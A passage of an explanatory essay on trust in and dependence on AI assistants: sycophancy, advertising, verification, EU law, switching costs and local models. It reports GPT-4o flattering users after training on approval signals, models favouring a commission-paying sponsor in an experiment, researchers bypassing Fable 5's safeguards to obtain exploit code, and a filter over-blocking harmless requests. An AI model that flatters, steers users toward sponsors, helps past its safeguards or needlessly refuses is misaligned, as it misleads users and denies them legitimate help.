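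In OpenAI's review, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and released the model anyway. In the terms used by Chin and colleagues, users' approval was a proxy that had drifted from the goal, and the control loop failed at sensing.

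The company noticed the problem over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, someone who asked ChatGPT the same question several times could have received answers from the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes had too little detail. It promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. Willison (2025) called its first explanation, published a few days earlier, "relatively thin". The later one is unusually detailed, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI for almost all of it. They could see that ChatGPT had started flattering users, but they couldn't examine the reward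 signals or their weights. They can now see which updates OpenAI announces, but they can't easily detect a change it doesn't announce.

### Advertising next to the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its Free plan and its low-cost Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that advertisements will not influence answers, which it calls "answer independence", and that they will be labelled and visually separate from answers. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but not conversations.

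OpenAI chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements they have responded to before. A tenant's questions about his heating may therefore affect which advertisements he sees below the answer, though OpenAI says no landlord can pay to affect the answer itself. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the Free plan can avoid advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day.

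EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI says it separates advertisements from ChatGPT's answers. One system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible advertisements. A language model nominates candidates, other software checks them for relevance and compliance with policy, and an auction sets the placement and price. OpenAI says these services use different models and code from the system that writes the reply. AI Beat (2026) summarises an outside analysis of the traffic between ChatGPT and the browser, which found that advertisements arrive in the same stream as the answer but as distinct objects. This fits OpenAI's description of what reaches the screen, but it can't show what influenced the model when it wrote the answer.

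The separation could also be genuine but incomplete. If a company trained its model to keep people talking because longer conversations have room for more advertisements, advertising would have shaped the answers without any advertiser's data entering them. Nothing published shows that OpenAI does this, but it has a growing reason to. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to earn $2.5 billion in advertising revenue this year and $100 billion by 2030. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August.

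Outside studies have so far tested questions related to whether advertisements change an assistant's answers, but not that question itself. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* describes a study by SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking advertisements. SE Ranking put 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT and got an advertisement with about 26% of them. About 14% of the advertisements were no more relevant to their own question than to a random one, which is some evidence of how well ChatGPT matches advertisements to questions.

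A working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze comes a little closer to testing answer independence. They counted visits that ChatGPT's ordinary answers sent to 1,898 websites and estimated that these fell by about 6–8% after advertising arrived, compared with the EU, which had none at the time. The estimate is shaky because, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* notes, the check on earlier trends also flagged a problem in 49 of 100 simulated launches without advertisements. Even if visits did fall, people could have clicked on advertisements instead or used ChatGPT less. To test answer independence directly, researchers would have to compare answers to the same questions on accounts with and without advertising, before and after a particular company started to advertise. Even then, they could rule out only effects large enough to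 stand out from the normal variation in answers.

The rules on where advertisements may appear are easier to follow, but a user can still read an outdated page. In April OpenAI stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Its February announcement, though updated three times, still says that they cannot appear near "sensitive or regulated topics". OpenAI has changed its advertising policies four times in five months, most recently to cover housing and job listings. Lawyers cannot advertise their advice, so a tenant who asks about his rights shouldn't see an offer to represent him.

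Advertising may also move closer to the text of an assistant's replies. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is working on a reply. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people. Google's rules already allow ads inside its AI-written search summaries in some markets, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that letting companies pay for a higher place in the answers would be "catastrophic", as reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*.

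A business that builds an assistant can already tell the model which products earn the business money. Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes an experiment that did this with 23 models. Each model had to help someone choose between a cheap flight and a more expensive one that paid the platform a commission. The researchers hinted at the platform's interest but didn't order the model to serve it, because they wanted to see how far it would favour the sponsor without being told to. Models differed in how often they favoured the sponsor. The researchers accept that ChatGPT's current advertisements, which appear outside the answer, cannot distort the text in the ways they studied.

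Users may have a simple defence against this kind of steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding a request for a comparison, about thirty tokens long (a sentence or two), to the user's question removed the effect in every model, except when the sponsored products were themselves harmful. A tenant could similarly ask for a table of all his legal options with the risks of each. But the models in these experiments had only a mild hint in their instructions, and the request might work less well on a model with strict instructions or one whose training favoured the sponsor.

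### What the developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both publish long documents on how their models should behave. Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, OpenAI's instructions outrank a deployer's, which outrank a user's. Deployers may restrict what a model discusses and tell it to keep their instructions confidential. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy. A model should have no agenda of its own towards the user, avoid flattery, and support people's ties with others instead of encouraging emotional reliance on itself. OpenAI also promises further transparency when it adapts a model significantly through system prompts or because of local law.

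Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The document ranks the company, deployers and users in roughly the same order, but leaves more to the model's judgement. Deployers may limit or adjust what Claude does, but may not turn it against its users' basic interests. Claude should always be willing to tell people what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere. It may decline to reveal its instructions or which model a product uses, but should not deny being Claude. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection, so someone who wants working code need not be taught how to write it.

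Both sets of rules would let the property manager limit its assistant to maintenance requests. Under Anthropic's rules, the assistant should then tell the tenant that it can't advise him on withholding rent. Ordering the assistant to tell him falsely that he has no remedy would break both sets of rules, because it would deceive him in a way that harms him. The difficult case is an assistant that gives correct advice about maintenance but never mentions that it has left something out, so the tenant has little reason to ask.

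Outsiders can test an assistant's behaviour against the published rules by asking many questions with many different system prompts, and they can publish the failures. They can't see how much weight the rules had in training. Behaviour can diverge far from the rules, as it did when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o even though its Model Spec already discouraged flattery. Anthropic also says its constitution doesn't cover some of its specialised models. The documents are still useful because without them nobody could tell whether a given answer was a mistake or what the company intended.

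### Ways to check from outside

A user who pays for one model may receive another, because a provider can save money by running a smaller or compressed version. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a statistical check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the hosted service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected an altered model about 77% of the time in the median case. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

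A difference doesn't prove bad faith, since a provider may have rounded the weights to save memory with little effect on quality. The test also needs a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as OpenAI's. They can compare this month's answers with last month's, but that only shows whether something changed. The test can't identify which part changed either, because a new system prompt can also shift the answers.

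Occasional substitution is especially hard to catch. Suppose the advertised model answers "yes" to a test question 70% of the time and a cheaper one 50% of the time (invented numbers again). A tester can usually tell them apart with a hundred answers from each. If the provider sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, and the tester needs about a hundred times as many answers. A dishonest provider could also try to recognise testers and send their requests to the advertised model.

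*Attestation* is cryptographic evidence of which software a remote machine is running, and it avoids the guesswork. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone:

1. Apple records a cryptographic fingerprint of each software release in a public log, which it can add to but cannot quietly rewrite.
2. The server's hardware signs a statement of the fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
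3. The phone checks the statement against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with a listed release can read it.

Apple also lets researchers inspect the published software for any release that keeps or leaks people's data. The method relies on the server's chips being sound and on researchers doing these inspections. It also relies on the phone performing the check correctly, and Apple controls the phone's software too.

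If xAI had attested both its software and its system prompt, anyone could have seen on 14 May that the running prompt didn't match the published one. But attestation doesn't show whose interests the software serves. A property manager could publish a prompt telling its assistant to discourage tenants from withholding rent, run it unchanged and pass every check. The tenant would still need someone to read the prompt and explain what it meant.

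One reason for outside audits is that an auditor with access to the reward signals, the deployers' instructions and the advertising code could settle questions that no experiment on the finished answers can. For example, she could find out whether advertising revenue affects how OpenAI trains its models. But the company usually decides what she may see and often pays her, and her findings describe the system only as it was when she examined it. Models and advertising policies change every few months, so a yearly audit would miss a lot unless the company also had to keep records for her of every change between audits.

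### What European law makes companies disclose

Two sets of disclosure duties in the European Union's AI Act affect ordinary assistants today. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 53, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, requires developers to publish a summary of their training material and give technical documentation to businesses that build on their models. The stricter duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, don't apply yet.

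A property manager in Europe therefore has to make sure that tenants aren't misled into thinking the assistant is a member of staff. The developer may give the manager documentation about the model, but neither article requires the manager to share it with tenants. Tenants also have no right under either article to read the instructions the manager wrote for the assistant or to be told when they change. Consumer law may protect a tenant if the assistant deceives them, but the tenant would first have to discover the deception.

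## What it takes to leave an AI provider

A tenant who discovers that his property manager's assistant leaves out legal remedies can take his legal questions elsewhere. But he may still have to request repairs through that assistant if the manager no longer answers the phone. Even an assistant he chose himself can be hard to leave, because he needs a replacement, his documents in a form the replacement can use, and enough time to switch before his next deadline.

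### Three ways out

The tenant can move to another provider, run a model himself or work without AI.

| Exit | What makes it practicable | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider | A rival good enough for the task, files it can open, time to move | A cause that affects both services, such as a government order |
| A model one runs oneself | Downloaded weights, suitable hardware, someone to install and maintain the software | A model too weak for the task, or nobody to fix it |
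| Working without AI | The skill, or a person who has it, and the original documents | Lost practice, or an institution that accepts only its own AI system |

Changing the app doesn't always mean changing the provider. Two legal chatbots with different names may run on the same company's model, so a tenant who switches from one to the other may have left only the deployer. If the provider withdraws the model, both chatbots may stop working. A model on his own laptop avoids this problem because nobody can take back a copy he already has, but he has to set it up before he needs it.

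Working without AI depends partly on skills that may have faded, though people can get help from others who have them. A tenant, for example, can go to a legal aid office. Working without AI also depends on whether institutions allow it. If a court accepted filings only through an AI-guided form, the tenant would have to use it even with a good lawyer.

In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on AI sovereignty, Tran (2026) argues that whether an alternative is feasible depends on the decision being made, the acceptable level of service, the resources available and the time horizon. By that standard, a tenant whose appeal is due on Friday can't feasibly switch to an assistant that takes a month to get used to.

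### Switching costs and the lock-in margin

*Switching cost* is everything a user loses or must spend to move to another provider or to do without AI. For someone who relies on an assistant, it has four main parts:

- *Lost memory.* Assistant memory is what an assistant stores about a user across conversations and uses in later answers. A new assistant knows nothing about the tenant's lease, his arrears or the letters he has sent.
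- *Relearning.* He has to find out how to phrase his requests and which answers to distrust. If he has learned that his old assistant gets dates wrong, that won't help him with one that gets dates right and invents quotations.
- *Rebuilt workflows.* His saved instructions, templates and links to his calendar or files may not work with the new service.
- *Attachment.* He may miss the old assistant's manner.

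Organisations have more to rebuild. According to Tran, an essential service that leaves a cloud provider may have to rewrite applications for a different interface, move large datasets, replace the systems that identify users and monitor the service, rebuild customised models and retrain staff.

Switching costs let a provider offer worse service than its rivals without losing its users, and a short derivation gives the limit. Suppose the current assistant is worth *v* dollars a month to a user, after its price, and a rival is worth *w*. Switching costs *S* once, and the user expects to need an assistant for another *T* months. Staying is worth *vT* in total, and switching is worth *wT* − *S*. The user therefore does at least as well by staying as long as

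*w* − *v* ≤ *S*/*T*.

The right-hand side is the *lock-in margin*, or how much worse the current service can be each month before it pays to leave. In an invented example where *S* is $400 and *T* is 24 months, the margin is about $17 a month. The provider could raise its price by that much, or add advertising that annoys the user equally, and he would still have no financial reason to leave. If importing the service's memory of him into the rival cut *S* to $100, the margin would fall to about $4 a month.

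*T* matters as much as *S*. If companies keep overtaking one another and the user expects the rival's lead to last only three months, he has to recover his $400 in that time, and the margin rises to $133 a month. Rapid progress can therefore make people less willing to switch, even though it gives them more reasons to.

Competition for new users limits how far a provider can exploit the margin. New users have no switching cost yet, so a company that raises its price for everyone will lose them to rivals. A user can also reduce *S* by using a second assistant alongside the first, because he then already knows how the second one behaves. The formula leaves out users who stay from habit without comparing alternatives, and it is hard to apply to attachment, since few people could put a monetary value on missing an assistant.

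### Whether memory makes leaving harder every month

Brcic argues that an assistant's value to its user grows faster than linearly with the depth of its memory, and calls this "Network Effect 2.0". He borrows the idea from two rules of thumb about networks. Metcalfe's law bases a network's value on the number of possible pairs of users, which grows roughly with the square of the number of users. Reed's law bases it on the number of possible groups of users, which grows exponentially. Brcic replaces users with memories, since an assistant might draw an insight from any combination of them.

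The paper doesn't measure the value curve, which Brcic leaves to future work. He reports that he preferred the assistant that knew him best for his more complex tasks. His analogy also has a weakness, because the number of possible combinations is a poor guide to how many are useful. Twenty stored facts form 190 pairs and more than a million larger groups, but combining a tenant's nut allergy with the size of his deposit is useless. The most useful facts may also come early. Once an assistant knows the tenant's lease type and hearing date, the hundredth fact may add very little, and some old facts will be out of date.

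The shape of the curve affects how strongly memory locks people in. The next table continues the invented example of a user with $300 worth of memory built up over two years and $100 of other switching costs. It shows the lock-in margin for someone who expects to need an assistant for another 24 months.

| How the value of memory grows | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
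| Slower than time (square root) | $13 | $17 | $22 |
| In proportion to time | $10 | $17 | $29 |
| Faster than time (square) | $7 | $17 | $54 |

If Brcic is right, users who compare assistants in their first year will underestimate how hard it will be to leave in their fourth. How value grows with the number of memories also affects how much a partial export preserves. Moving half of the memories would keep a quarter of their value if value grows with the square of their number, but about 71% if it grows with the square root. In the second case, a user could type out a page of important facts for the new assistant and lose little.

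Brcic suggests measuring switching costs by how much productivity people lose, how long they take to perform equally well on a new platform, how attached they are to the old one, and whether memory makes them stay. Researchers could test the last of these by randomly assigning people to assistants with and without memory. Brcic also claims that memory is the strongest form of lock-in yet created, but this is a guess until someone runs such studies.

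### What survives a transfer

Users can sometimes move a memory simply by asking the old assistant to write out what it has stored about them and pasting the text into a new one. ChatGPT also lets users download their conversations. A transcript can be a poor substitute for a memory, because the new assistant has to work out which of several thousand messages matter. A short summary is easier to use, but the old assistant selects its contents and may leave out or invent details.

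Neither file contains everything a user has built up. The software around the model controls when a stored fact comes up, and a rival's software may bring it up at the wrong moment or never. Permission to read the tenant's email or calendar doesn't transfer either, so he has to grant it again to the new service. But an import does carry over mistakes. If the old assistant recorded that he has a fixed-term lease when he rents month to month, the new one receives the same error, and he loses a chance to notice it while explaining his case again.

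A simple test would compare the new assistant's answers with no memory, with an imported memory, and with one it had built itself over several months. Suppose, again using invented figures, that its answers are useful 60%, 72% and 80% of the time. The import then preserves 12 of the 20 percentage points that memory adds, or 60% of the benefit. On the earlier figures, *S* would fall from $400 to $220 instead of to $100, leaving a margin of about $9 a month.

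Portability also creates privacy risks. After an import, two companies hold the user's history unless the first one deletes it, and a landlord or abusive partner who obtains the exported file gets the whole history at once. Brcic thinks portability could undo much of the lock-in, but he also attributes lock-in to emotional dependence, which a portable file doesn't address.

### When access ends without the user's choice

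Users don't always get to decide when to leave a provider. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On the evening of 12 June it switched off both in response to a US export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

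Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models could do the same. The company has an interest in that account, and the government has not set out its evidence in comparable detail. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

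The damage to users was probably modest. They could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't cover, and few of them can have built much around Fable in three days. The same order against a model that people had used for a year would have done far more damage. The restored Fable also behaved differently, because a new filter blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

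Moving to another American company might not have protected users for long. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Someone who wants a second provider as a backup therefore needs to consider what could make both unavailable at once.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. It had already removed the model once, in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had said they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. OpenAI's reason for the second removal was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

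OpenAI argued that its newer GPT-5.2 had many of the features people liked in GPT-4o, but many GPT-4o users were still angry (TechRadar, 2026). Some built their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which was possible partly because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for the time being through its API, the paid interface for software developers. This option suited people who could write software or follow instructions for it. Everyone else kept their accounts and past conversations but lost the model, and downloading the transcripts did not help users who were attached to its way of talking.

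A change of ownership threatened developers' access to OpenAI's models in Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several providers. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November. Its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It acknowledged that developers who used its models in Cursor would be the most affected.

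OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Even after a cutoff, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models there by paying for their own API access at standard prices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). That would have preserved only part of what they had, because several of Cursor's most convenient features need model access that runs through Cursor itself (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

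Developers had 76 days' notice, but the reversal meant that those who moved promptly had paid for a switch they didn't need. Suppose a planned move costs a small company $2,000 of staff time and a rushed one after the cutoff costs $5,000 (illustrative figures). Moving early makes sense only if the chance of a cutoff is above 40%. A cheaper precaution is to try the company's main tasks on another model and record what breaks. This makes a rushed move less expensive and is useful even if there is no cutoff.

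Customers can be forced to switch models even if they stay with the same provider. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and related models from its API on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that any program still calling the old models will get an error, not an answer from the replacement. Versions that customers have trained further on their own examples stop working the same day. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini raises the price per million tokens (short pieces of text) from $0.25 to $1 for input and from $2 to $5 for output. A company that sends 100 million tokens a month and receives 20 million would pay $200 instead of $65. A smaller new model would cost $20, if it does the job well enough.

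### What European law gives a user who leaves

Three European laws help people take their data with them. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people get the personal data they have given a company in a structured, machine-readable format and pass it to another. It applies when the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. The company normally has a month to respond, so the right is little help to a tenant who has only a week left to appeal.

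The words "provided to" are the hardest part of the portability right to apply to assistant memory. European regulators read them as covering what people type and what a service observes them doing, but not what it infers from that. The tenant's messages about his arrears are therefore clearly portable. A stored note that he is anxious and prefers cautious advice probably isn't, so he may have no right to take in reusable form the notes that make the assistant seem to know him. He can still ask to see them under a separate right of access.

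The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers switching between cloud services. Providers can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, they may no longer charge for switching. Customers can take their input and output data but not the provider's trade secrets, so a company could leave with its prompts and answers but not the model that produced the answers. A hosted assistant plausibly fits the act's definition of a cloud service, although the definition doesn't mention AI models.

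The Digital Markets Act goes further for a few very large companies, which the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. It requires them to give users free, continuous, real-time access to the data those users provide or generate on designated major platforms. A user could then keep a second assistant up to date and be ready to leave at any time. But the requirement covers only the designated platforms. Virtual assistants can qualify, but the act has no separate category for chatbots, and it doesn't cover a small company's assistant, however dependent its users are.

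All three laws are designed for users who want to leave a service that is still there to cooperate. None of them would have kept Fable 5 running, given GPT-4o's users the model or required OpenAI to keep supplying Cursor. They also can't ensure that a rival uses the transferred data well, or replace what the user had learned about the old assistant's mistakes. A law requiring longer notice would have helped GPT-4o's users more than better export files would have.

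### Why leaving cannot replace having a say

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and try to change it, which he called *voice*. When people leave, the organisation learns that something is wrong but not what. A provider that loses a thousand subscribers in a month can't tell from the number whether they disliked the price, the advertising or an omission about tenants' rights.

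The two can support each other, since a company has more reason to act on a complaint when the person making it could leave. The GPT-4o protests are consistent with this. In August 2025, OpenAI brought the model back after complaints from paying subscribers, who could switch to a competitor. By February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, so losing them would have cost the company little, and the protests failed. This is only one possible explanation, because other things had also changed, including the models OpenAI could offer instead.

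Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's best-known example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient despite competition from trucks. He argued that the trucks drew away the customers who would have complained most, and that the railway had little reason to improve for the rest because it could count on public money. Something similar could happen if the users who check an assistant's legal quotations left as soon as they found a false one. The provider would lose its best source of error reports, and the remaining users would be those least likely to notice errors.

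Tran separates the two abilities for institutions. *Retained option value* is how far an institution can in practice change course after it has committed resources to a system. It may change the system, move to another provider, replace a component, go back to a simpler process, or stop using the system while keeping the service going. *Authoritative corrigibility* is the ability to connect a substantiated challenge to a decision that can change practice. It requires a way to record evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the power to carry out the decision.

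Tran uses two imaginary hospitals to show why an institution needs both the authority to correct problems with an AI system and a practicable way to leave it. In the first, an oversight committee can order the system's suspension, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. In the second, moving to a different system would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider a doctor's evidence that the current one is failing.

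The case of GPT-4o's users was more like the second hospital's. They could complain to OpenAI, which changed its mind once in response, but it didn't have to give them a reasoned answer that anyone else could review. Anthropic had a similar complaint about the government. It accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe models, but said that the order against Fable 5 did not come from a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Anthropic's customers had even less say in the order, although many of them lost access.

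Tran developed these concepts by combining earlier research and did not measure outcomes, and the national statistics in the review include little data on whether leaving is feasible. But according to Tran, a tested migration, a funded plan for keeping the service running and staff who still know how to run it are stronger evidence that an institution could leave than a list of other suppliers or a right to cancel. Keeping these options open costs money, and Tran accepts that no institution can remove every dependency. The same standard also applies to the tenant, who learns more from taking one old question and its documents to a second assistant than from knowing that other assistants exist.

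### When everyone else uses the same system

A tenant can stop using an assistant on his own phone but may still depend on its model. His landlord could use it to draft the eviction claim, the housing office to sort his letters and the court to summarise the case for the judge, and the tenant can't opt out of these uses. Hirschman made a related point about public services. Parents who move their child to a private school can't entirely leave the public schools, because they still live in a society that those schools help to shape.

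When institutions share a model, its errors are also harder to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that the landlord, the housing office and the court each use a model that misreads a certain kind of tenancy in 2% of cases. If they use three models whose errors are unrelated, all three models will misread the same case about eight times in a million. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, all three institutions will get the wrong reading in 2% of cases. Real errors would fall between these extremes. The tenant's own assistant might flag the error if it runs on a different model, but he would still need a clerk or judge who must consider his evidence and can correct the record.

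His departure puts almost no pressure on the provider either. If the housing office handles 10,000 cases a year with the system, the provider earns the same from the office whether or not he uses an assistant at home. It would matter much more if the office left, or if several offices left together. The people who sign the contracts make those decisions, and tenants influence them through elections, complaints and tenants' organisations. A clerk whose employer requires the system has even less freedom to leave it, because she may lose her job if she does.

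The employers and public offices that choose AI systems are the ones that most need to be able to leave a provider. When a housing office buys an AI assistant, it can require an export format that another supplier has already imported, notice before the model changes, and a way of handling cases by hand that staff practise. Even if it never changes supplier, the office can help tenants by naming an official who must respond to their evidence that the system has made a mistake and who has the power to correct their cases.

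## Running AI on one's own device or on someone else's servers

Of the three ways to leave a provider, running a model oneself depends least on other people's permission. A tenant with a model on his laptop could draft his appeal without an account or an internet connection. Whether he also controls the model depends on who can change the software around it, which on many devices is the manufacturer.

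### Five arrangements

The table compares five ways of running an assistant. Attestation, in the second row, is cryptographic evidence of what software a remote machine is running. Apple uses it for its AI servers.

| Arrangement | Who can read the conversation | Who can change the model | Who can cut access | Who can repair a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | The provider, and often the deployer | The provider | The provider, or a government that orders it to | The provider, for everyone at once |
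| Hosted model with attestation | Only the user, if the chips and the published software are sound | The provider, though outsiders can see that the software has changed | The provider, or a government that orders it to | The provider, for everyone at once |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | The company that owns the servers, unless it uses attestation | Whoever installed the model | The server company, but the user can run the same weights elsewhere | The user, or someone they pay |
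| On-device model under the vendor's control | Anyone who can get into the device, and the vendor if its software sends data back | The vendor, through updates | The vendor, through an update or an account check | The vendor, for everyone who installs the update |
| On-device open-weight model under the user's control | Anyone who can get into the device | The user | Nobody from a distance | The user, if they know how |

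People who rent a server and install an open-weight model on it decide which version runs. If they instead pay a company for the model's answers, they have to trust it to run the published weights unaltered, and the tests by Gao and her colleagues suggest that some companies don't. Either way, they can move to another company that offers the same weights. Customers of a closed model can do this only if its owner licenses it to several hosts.

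People mean several things by privacy, which makes it hard to say who can read a conversation. Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026), in *DICOMPUTE*, distinguish keeping data in an approved country, controlling the operator and the keys, encrypting messages in transit, and hiding messages from the operator while the computer processes them. Encrypting a message in transit doesn't hide it from the operator, since an ordinary server has to decrypt it before the model can answer. A local system keeps the message in the building, but whoever administers the machine can still read it. The researchers work for the XDC Network, which is behind the system they describe, but these distinctions apply to any product.

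A tenant who shares a laptop with his flatmate may therefore have less privacy with a local model than with an attested server. He may also be wrong about which of his questions stay on the device, since some phones process easy requests locally and send harder ones to a data centre. He can check by switching off the network and seeing whether the assistant still works. Kakkad and colleagues point out that a rule about where data may go also has to hold during retries, logging and emergency fallbacks.

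### Moving the computation does not move the power

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, describes an AI agent that runs on a personal machine with permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise. She writes that such an agent "changes where the computation happens without changing who holds the power".

Suppose the tenant's phone has a built-in assistant that answers legal questions offline. Nobody at the manufacturer reads his question about withholding rent. The next month, an update adds an instruction to recommend a law firm that pays the manufacturer, and the assistant starts to do so. Although the assistant ran on his own phone, the manufacturer had what Pettit calls standby control over it the whole time.

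People can also control a model that runs on someone else's server. A tenants' association that installs an open-weight model on a rented server can choose the version, write the instructions and move to another host, even if the server is hundreds of miles away. Roughly speaking, the computer's location affects who can read the conversation and whether the assistant works offline. Who can change or withdraw the model depends on who has a usable copy of the weights and who controls the software.

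Two practical tests show whether users control the AI device they own: whether they can refuse an update and keep the assistant working, and whether they can copy the model to another manufacturer's machine and run it there. A vendor-controlled assistant will usually fail the second test, and may fail the first as soon as it needs to check the owner's account.

### What fits on a home computer

Memory sets the first limit. Developers often shrink a model by *quantisation*, which stores each parameter (one of the weights) with fewer bits. A model with 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs

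120 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 60 GB.

The machine also needs memory for the conversation and the software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made this calculation in 2025 for NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 6.6 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and 2 GB for overhead. That leaves room for a model of about 40 billion parameters, a third of the size in the example. *Reasoning models*, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, need more memory. At 20,000 tokens the conversation takes about 15 GB, and by the same arithmetic the card then holds a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

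Memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read from memory, limits the speed. To write one token, the chip has to read every parameter that the model uses for it, so

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

At 250 GB per second, a 120-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters can write at most about 4 tokens a second, or roughly three words. Many newer models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If 5 billion are active, the chip reads 2.5 GB per token, and the limit rises to 100 tokens a second. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it finishes would take about 83 minutes at 4 tokens a second and a little over three minutes at 100. But the mixture of experts needs the same 60 GB of memory as the other model, because the next token may use parameters that are currently inactive.

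This ceiling assumes that the chip generates one token each time it reads the parameters. NVIDIA describes a way around it: a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them in a single pass. Together with other improvements, this doubled the speed of a 27-billion-parameter model. Data centres have a further advantage because a server can read the parameters once to generate the next token for many users, while a home computer reads them for one person.

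The machines NVIDIA designed for this purpose were due in October 2026. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) explains that the processor and graphics unit of their RTX Spark chip share one pool of memory, so the graphics unit can hold a larger model than its own memory would allow. The maximum memory is 128 GB, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026), which also reports a less powerful version for laptops. Smartprix's *Nvidia Enters The Consumer Laptop Market At Computex 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers planned more than 30 laptops and about ten desktops, and puts the memory bandwidth at up to 300 GB per second. With these specifications, a 120-billion-parameter model fits comfortably and could write up to 5 tokens a second if all its parameters are active, or up to 120 if only 5 billion are.

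NVIDIA says the chip can run such a model with a million tokens of context, about the length of several long books. On Epoch AI's 2025 assumptions, that much context would take up more than 800 GB on top of the model, so the claim can only be true for models that store their context far more compactly.

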